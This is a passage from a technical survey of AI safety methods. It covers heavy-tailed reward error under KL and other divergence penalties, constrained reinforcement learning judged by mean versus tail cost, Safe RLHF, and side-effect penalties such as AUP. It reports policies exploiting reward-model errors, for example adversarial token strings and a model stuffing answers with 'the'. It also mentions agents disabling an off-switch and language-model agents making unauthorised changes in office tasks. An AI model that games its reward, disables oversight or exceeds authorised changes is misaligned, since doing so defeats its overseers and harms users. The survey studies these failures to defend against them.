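The other three theorems assume that X and V are independent. In Theorem 4, both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, so the expected utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β approaches 0. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the error factor e^(X/β) does not weaken the preference for high V.

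Theorems 5 and 6 apply to a policy that uses a threshold instead of the penalty. The policy draws at random from the reference policy's answers that score at least t, as a quantilizer does.

- In Theorem 5, the error has a heavy tail (of a slightly restricted kind) and V has a sufficiently lighter one. Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches the ordinary average E[V] as t grows, so strict selection gains nothing.
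- In Theorem 6, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit. Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity.

A quantilizer with a very small q can therefore lose all its benefit to heavy-tailed error, although its cap on density ratios still holds.

Independence matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V, and its tail is light. Yet the highest scores almost all go to ordinary answers with large errors, so stricter selection cannot push the average utility above a fixed level. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better of the ordinary answers, so the limit is 1.)

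### When the heavy tail is in the cost

These theorems concern errors in the reward, but Theorem 1 holds for any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean, so we can apply it to cost by replacing U with c. If the cost is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, no positive KL budget bounds expected cost.

When cost is heavy-tailed, a policy can be arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence and still be arbitrarily more harmful on average. This is worse for safety than catastrophic Goodhart, where expected utility only falls back to the reference level. That result assumes utility is light-tailed, which fails here because the heavy-tailed cost is part of utility.

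It may also be less likely, because training directly favours large positive errors in the reward but favours large costs only if costly answers also score well.

Bounding the reward does not bound the cost. Kwa and colleagues point out that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they also give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designers clip its profits and losses to a fixed range. The agent then has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

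### Tests of reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and estimated a tail index.

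The small model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The evidence therefore favoured light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

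Two further experiments used artificial heavy tails. In one, a simulation picked the best of up to 65,536 samples. True utility kept rising with the number of samples when the error was normally distributed, but with lognormal or Student-t error it usually peaked at between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. In the other, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Training adjusted the KL penalty towards a fixed target, but the model still filled its answers with "the" and its reward passed one billion, which clipping the reward would have prevented.

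The theorems show that bad policies with a small KL exist, but training need not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow without limit under an ordinary penalty, which could let true utility grow too. They are more worried about systems that cap the KL or steer it towards a target. In those systems, once the expected reward is large, a policy can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

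Their light-tailed finding is also hard to reconcile with earlier work, which found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality. They suggest that quality falls because errors and utility are not independent, and answers with large errors tend to be bad. A light-tailed reward is therefore not enough to show that a KL penalty is safe.

### Heavier tails under attack

In the later paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found a heavier tail under attack. They trained a language model to attack a reward model with 8 billion parameters, using token sequences that can score extremely well even when they are nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's.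 The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A tail heavier than a normal distribution's is not necessarily heavy in the strict sense, but the result shows that tests on ordinary text can miss a heavier tail that appears under optimisation.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with a *Rényi divergence* of order s, which depends on the average of the density ratio raised to the power s. It approaches the KL divergence as s approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at s = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as s goes to infinity. They prove that for any order above 1, a limit on this divergence keeps the expected reward finite when the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. This condition includes many heavy tails for which a limit on KL fails.

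It does not cover Pareto tails, which are heavier still. For a Pareto tail with index a, Hölder's inequality gives a bound only if the cost has a finite moment of order s/(s − 1), so s must be greater than a/(a − 1). This means s must be above 1.5 for an index of 3, above 3 for an index of 1.5, and above 11 for an index of 1.1. A designer who expects a very heavy tail therefore ends up with a constraint close to the quantilizer's cap.

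In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the training reward a heavier tail by raising scores to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs and order. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. All the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than its different shape.

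### What a chi-squared penalty adds

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times more likely than it is under the reference policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R/β = 20, the two limits are about 485 million and 21.

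The second limit is a cap on density ratios, so Taylor's inequality applies. For every non-negative cost, even one with infinite variance, the optimal policy's expected cost is at most about 21 times the reference policy's. This bound is stronger than the general chi-squared bound, but it requires a bounded reward and a policy trained close to the optimum. A trained network may not be close to the optimum on rare answers.

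Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for true reward. Suppose the proxy reward (the one used in training) and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. Measure each policy's improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, and the proxy improves by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 1.125 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the guarantee allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.375 standard deviations. The guarantee requires both rewards to have finite variance, and a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to a disaster absent from the data.

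The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. RLHF usually compares only the probabilities of actions, which can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, a slight preference for smaller doses pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in this simulation. The reference policy's true reward was −72,600, and training with no penalty lowered it to −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions reached −73,400, while penalties on visits to states and actions reached −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. In this case, comparing visits instead of action probabilities improved the reward much more than replacing KL with chi-squared.

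The choice of divergence also matters less if the policy cannot move far from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the gap is small when all the available policies stay near the reference.

### Pessimism when choosing among answers

Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty after training, when a system picks one answer from many. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's answers. Under best-of-N, the average error on the chosen answer can grow to √N · ε. Their method instead samples answers with probabilities that follow the chi-squared optimum, and for a fixed penalty, its guarantee does not worsen as N grows.

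In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidate answers, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on the reward model. With the weakest reward model, ordinary best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error. With the strongest, ordinary best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%.

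*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that this kind of penalty is too conservative because it penalizes good unusual answers as much as bad ones. Its own penalty depends on how poorly a small network predicts the reward model's internal response to each answer. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on the same kind of school problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, and to 22.1% when the system ignored the reward and chose the most familiar answer. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only a simplified linear model and gives no bound that holds for every cost. A harmful answer that looks familiar would receive little or no penalty.

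## Checking a constrained reinforcement learner with a budget on mean cost

Quantilizers and distance penalties bound harm relative to a trusted policy, but constrained reinforcement learning does not use one. The designer specifies a cost and a budget, and the learner tries to maximize reward while keeping its average cost within that budget.

### The constrained problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, a distribution over starting states, and a budget d. An episode's return, R, is the sum of its rewards, and its cost, C, is the sum of its step costs. The learner must

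maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Even a high-probability safety guarantee may cover only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy chosen during learning meets the limit on *expected* cost.

The best policy may use up its budget by choosing at random between a safe action and a costly one. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), when the constraint is binding, the optimal policy is generally deterministic except in one state, where it randomises between two actions. Suppose a robot can take a safe road, with a reward of 10 and no cost, or a short cut, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 100. Under a budget of 25, the best policy takes the short cut one time in four. Its average reward is 15, but each trip by the short cut has a cost of four times the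 budget.

### What the multiplier responds to

Many constrained learners use the adjustable cost penalty from the first section, known as *Lagrangian relaxation*. Its weight, λ, is the multiplier. The learner maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and adjusts λ as it goes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, give the usual rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the mean cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

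With d = 25 and η = 0.01, policies A, B and C from the first section each lower λ by 0.15 per update, because each has a mean cost of 10. Each unit of cost subtracts λ from the objective, whether it is the first in a harmless episode or the thousandth in a disastrous one.

In practice, the learner estimates the mean from recent episodes, which makes the problem worse when losses are rare. If each update used ten episodes, the estimated mean cost of policy C would be zero in all but about one update in 100,000. The multiplier would fall to zero, and then a single loss of 10 million would raise it by about 10,000.

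McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a learner with a budget of 5 on mean cost in a maze with two routes. The long route always costs 4. The short one earns more reward and costs 2 without a guard but 20 with one. With a 15% chance of a guard, its mean cost is 4.7, within budget. With a 10% chance, the mean is 3.8, so by this measure the short route is safer than the long one. The learner took the short route in all ten training runs at both settings. An existing learner that constrained the worst 5% of outcomes found the long route in 60% of runs at the first setting and 30% at the second, and often got stuck before reaching the goal.

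Keswani and colleagues also show that CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, a limit on the tail with the same form as the quantilizer's. A mean of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250 over the worst tenth of episodes. A stricter budget of 2.5 on the mean would guarantee that the worst tenth average at most 25.

A multiplier may not even keep the mean cost within budget. *CSPO* (2026) describes how the standard updates can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) describes a different problem in a learner with a tail constraint. Heavy violations early in training can push the multiplier so high that the policy becomes overly cautious.

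### How discounting hides late harms

Many learners *discount* future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost counts half as much after 69 steps and less than 1% as much after 500.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for converting an undiscounted cost limit into a discounted one. For long episodes, it divides the permitted rate of dangerous steps by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a rate of one step in ten becomes a discounted limit of 10, and a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5. The formula assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly through the episode. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and dangerous for the next 500 has a discounted cost of only 0.65, about a quarter of the 2.5 limit, but its undiscounted cost is 500, which is 20 times the budget.

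In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) warn that discounting favours policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They instead constrain the long-run average cost per step, which gives late steps the same weight as early ones. But a single disaster barely changes this average. A loss of 10 million in a run of a billion steps adds 0.01 to the cost per step, and in an endless run it adds nothing. Their analysis also assumes ergodicity, which excludes harm that permanently removes options.

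### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied Lagrangian training to language models. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned to predict helpfulness, and a *cost model* learned to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

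Dai and colleagues first require every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they relax the constraint to a limit on the average cost, enforced by a multiplier. After three rounds of training, human annotators judged 2.45% of the model's answers to their test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. These percentages do not measure how serious the remaining harm was.

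The limit is also weaker than an ordinary budget on mean cost, because negative scores can offset harmful answers. Nine answers that score −5 and one that scores 40 have an average of −0.5. The cost model also makes mistakes, correctly classifying only about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee meeting even its average limit, and adds a high-confidence version. Newer work still starts from the average-cost form. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model writes each answer.

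*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses whole cost distributions instead. The method compares the costs of the new and original models' answers at each percentile and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. The designer can give more weight to the high-cost percentiles. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the version with CVaR weights gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its tail cost was lower.

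These results came from the same cost model that guided training. When another language model judged answers to adversarial prompts, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The method's requirement also counts only the percentiles that improve, so a model could meet it even if its worst answers became worse.

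### Five standard learners on three navigation tasks

Safety tests of constrained learners commonly report only average cost. Even Keswani and colleagues, who train with CVaR, give mean costs in their main results. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the tail, using Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right button among fixed and moving obstacles.

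The experiment covered five algorithms that constrain expected cost: SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS. Each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each with a new layout. The budget on mean cost was 25. The tail cost was the CVaR at α = 0.1, which here is the average cost of the ten costliest episodes. A policy was "tail-safe" if this average was also at most 25. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

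| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
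| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The tail cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO met the budget on mean cost, and its return was about a ninth of the best on the same task. The table therefore contains no policy that earns a high return and meets the budget on average but exceeds it in the tail. A lower mean can still come with a worse tail, since CPO's mean cost on PointGoal1 was less than half of TRPO-Lagrangian's but its tail cost was higher.

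### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs) predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In some versions, the robot pursues reward only where the prediction is favourable and otherwise tries to get out of danger.
- *Budget as state* (4 runs) adds the unspent part of the budget to what the robot observes. Once the robot has overspent, it receives a penalty in place of its reward.
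- *A tail-driven multiplier* (12 runs) replaces the mean in the update rule with the CVaR of the last ten episodes, or with their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With ten episodes, the worst tenth is a single episode.
- *A tail estimate for each action* (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future costs after each action and penalises the action for the upper part of that distribution.

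All four failed in the same way. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies with full test results on that task, including an unconstrained one for reference, was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero at every setting and the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

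These robots stopped doing most of their task but still did not become safe. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so that a penalty on danger also discourages the task, but they did not isolate the cause. They trained each configuration only once.

### Locomotion and navigation

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit. On these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which penalises estimated tail costs and explores actions that might be better than expected. It was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3.

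On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian algorithms tested with it were tail-safe. No average return exceeded 8, and tail costs ranged from 76 to 475. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, which was within budget, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes was 204. That average can be at most ten times the overall mean, so almost all of the cost came from those episodes.

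The tail penalty does not explain the success in locomotion. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean cost, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, although its tail cost averaged 597 on HalfCheetah. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where the researchers tried it. On Hopper, its reward was also higher than the full method's, at 1,246 against 877. By contrast, WCSAC, an older method designed to limit the tail, averaged a tail cost of about 180 on Hopper.

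A stricter budget on the mean also made the tail safe in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with an internal budget of 10, and both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah at any budget tested. These were single runs, and both budgets are above the 2.5 that would guarantee a safe tail. The multiplier may matter more than the risk measure, since every version of OQ-SAC used a fixed multiplier chosen for the task. In one run on Ant with an adjustable multiplier, the return was 2,715 partway through training and −628 for the final policy.

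Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no reward.

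If a tenth or more of episodes exceed the budget, every episode in the worst tenth exceeds it, so the tail cost must too. A tail-safe policy therefore needs more than 90% of its episodes to be within budget, but that is not sufficient. In a PointGoal1 test with different numbers of hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget with two hazards, but the tail cost was 116.2 and the return was slightly negative. With one hazard, 90% were within budget, the return was 27.9 and the tail cost was 40.9. With eight, the return was still 26.8, but only 34% of episodes were within budget and the tail cost was 176.9. The test used one training run per setting and a fixed multiplier, so a stronger penalty might have made the one-hazard policy safe.

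### How far these results reach

At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the task from that of its cost structure. McCarthy and colleagues provide some evidence that navigation is not always so hard. They used modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10, which allows the same cost per step as a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps.

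| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

ORAC, the tail-constrained method on which OQ-SAC is based, reduced the tail cost to about the budget and kept most of the return. It had five times as much training as the policies in Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison, and ten runs per task. Its test was also milder, because a CVaR of 10 over the worst quarter allows up to 25 over the worst tenth, or 2.5 times the budget.

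McCarthy and colleagues also tested a simulated building that must stay at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts, with a cost budget of 720 per month-long episode. The mean-constrained learner's cost averaged 773 over all episodes and 861 over the worst 5%, only 11% more, so the mean was a fairly good guide to the tail in this case.

Tetteh and Fleming's estimates are rough, since most come from three training runs and each tail cost is an average of ten episodes. The cost of a 1,000-step episode also cannot exceed 1,000, which a robot incurs by speeding at every step. A hundred test episodes would usually miss a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes.

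## Checking a penalty on side effects

A constrained learner controls only the costs that its designer thought to specify. An *impact penalty* is meant to cover the rest. It reduces the reward when the agent changes the world, or changes what it could still achieve in it, so the designer doesn't have to list which changes are bad. A robot crossing a room then has a reason to avoid a vase that the designer never mentioned. The penalty is the size of the change from a *baseline*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and a weight sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

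### Low-impact AI, relative reachability and AUP

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes the goal U = u − μR, where u is the AI's task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. One version of R describes the world by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. R is then the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values.

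Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over policies. With γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. If the agent is in state s and the baseline is s′, the *relative reachability* penalty is

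d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

summed over all |S| states y. The preferred baseline is *stepwise inaction*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what happens if the agent stays idle afterwards.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the expected discounted total of auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a and then pursues that reward as well as it can. The baseline is again one step of doing nothing, written ∅:

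penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty. The idea is that an action that ruins many random goals probably also ruins the goal the designers had in mind. The penalty uses an absolute value so that gains in ability count too, since an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

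### The budget implied by the weight

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the penalty's weight, λ, can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. We can also bound the expected total penalty of an optimal policy. Suppose that doing nothing has no penalty and that no policy's expected total reward exceeds that of doing nothing by more than G. The optimal policy's expected total penalty is then at most G/λ, since otherwise doing nothing would score higher.

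With G = 1 and λ = 10, the expected penalty is at most 0.1. If a total loss always has a penalty of 1, Markov's inequality limits its probability to 10%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 requires λ = 10,000. At that weight, an action that is certain to cause a penalty of 0.0001 cancels out the task's entire value.

### Rare losses are cheap

With a penalty capped at 1 and a weight of 10, a guaranteed total loss subtracts 10 from the agent's score. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the same loss subtracts only 0.001 on average, so the agent accepts that risk for a reward gain of 0.01.

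The two methods average at different points. Relative reachability scores the state the agent actually reaches, so it applies the full penalty when the loss occurs, and the learner averages over outcomes when it maximises expected reward. AUP averages earlier, in each Q_i. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything lowers each Q_i by 0.01%, so the action has a penalty of 0.0001 whether or not the loss follows.

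Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities has the same weakness. If turning the AI on causes a catastrophe one time in 10,000 and otherwise changes nothing, no probability changes by more than 0.0001. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit and R to have none, so that the AI never accepts a large impact for a large gain. But a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this version of R has an upper limit too.

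### In AUP, gains can cancel losses

AUP takes the absolute value of the difference between two expected values, so possible gains and losses can cancel before the penalty is computed. An action with an even chance of raising or lowering attainable value by 0.5 therefore has a penalty of zero. A very small gain can also cancel a rare catastrophe. If an action destroys all attainable value one time in 10,000 and raises it by about 0.01% the rest of the time, the penalty is again zero, however large its weight.

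The gamble's possible gains and losses have to cancel for each auxiliary reward separately, so exact cancellation is unlikely when the rewards are varied. Partial cancellation is easier because an action that gives the agent slightly more freedom can raise many auxiliary values at once.

Scoring the state the agent reaches avoids this problem. Krakovna and colleagues define a version of AUP that compares the values of states instead of actions, which gives the even gamble a penalty of 0.5 whichever way it turns out. A designer could also apply CVaR to this kind of penalty, as McCarthy and colleagues do with ordinary costs. In the original AUP, the penalty for an action is already an average over its outcomes, so the designer can no longer separate out the bad ones.

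Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is closer to a worst case. It compares expected utility with the AI on and off, and takes the largest difference over many utility functions and many sets of additional facts. Suppose the AI's plan is disastrous only if there is a power cut. When the expectation is conditioned on a power cut, the good outcomes without one no longer offset the disaster. This works only if one of the sets includes the relevant fact.

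### A ceiling on catastrophe

Under AUP's default scaling, the penalty for losing all auxiliary value is exactly λ. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so it received the same penalty as destroying everything the agent could use. They noticed that agents with λ above 1 never finished the task, because the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

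Discounting also limits how heavily the penalty can count a permanent loss. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, attainable value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for γ = 0.996 and about 33 for γ = 0.97. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that if an agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, the states' attainable values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97 and k = 10, this is about 8.8, so the largest possible permanent loss counts less than four times as much as the largest change that takes ten steps to undo.

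Relative reachability levels off even faster. Krakovna and colleagues designed it because an older measure gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In their example with two vases and four possible states, breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75. In general, the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2^k, so the first vase adds 0.5, the tenth about 0.001 and the hundredth almost nothing. They suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if the designer knows which states matter.

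A ceiling keeps the expected penalty finite, even when the harm has an infinite mean, by assigning the same penalty to all of the worst outcomes.

### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

The early tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used three:

- In Sushi, the agent should reach a goal without taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.
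- In Vase, it should rescue a vase from a belt and not put it back.
- In Box, it should push a box aside without wedging it in a corner.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs per setting. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and the state-based version of AUP did well on all three. Using the starting state as the baseline led agents to take the sushi, and using a world where the agent had never acted led many agents to put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

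The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best true performance. This score included the side effect, and the agent never observed it. A designer cannot tune a weight this way against a disaster that never occurs during testing.

Turner and colleagues' 2019 test had five gridworlds. One involved a box and another a vase. In the other three, the agent could bump into a person, disable an off-switch or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 for achieving the goal, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for a side effect. With 30 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67, an AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five. An ordinary learner failed three, and an agent using relative reachability failed two. The relative reachability agent used an older baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with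 their design choices.

These worlds contained no rare or random catastrophe. The 2020 paper describes the standard gridworlds as deterministic, with one immediate side effect per level. It ran a harder test in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0 (2019)* had said that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments like this one.

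The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells, and its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. The baseline for AUP was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the reward alone. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, generated by a small network that had learned to compress images of the game.

| SafeLife task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
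|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create cells, with random yellow cells appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% |

The third task included chance events, but its score averaged frequent, modest damage, and the task contained no rare disasters. Using one auxiliary reward also makes cancellation easier, because only one value has to balance across a gamble's outcomes. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested side-effect penalty.

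### Side effects of language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects in evaluations instead of penalising them in training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change the agent made against that list. An example of a side effect is an agent commenting on a linked internal ticket when asked to reply to a customer.

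Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and 8.4% otherwise. By model, it ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In a smaller test on three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

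The benchmark measures how often agents overstep, not how much harm they cause, so a stray comment counts as much as a leaked document. Each model also attempted each task only once, and a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance per task would almost certainly not occur in 201 runs.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, each score the proposed action and a safe default such as doing nothing. The penalty is the absolute difference between each overseer's two scores, summed across overseers. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1. It raises the penalty's weight if the loss is above a target and lowers it if the loss is below, just as a Lagrangian learner adjusts its multiplier by comparing the mean cost with the budget.

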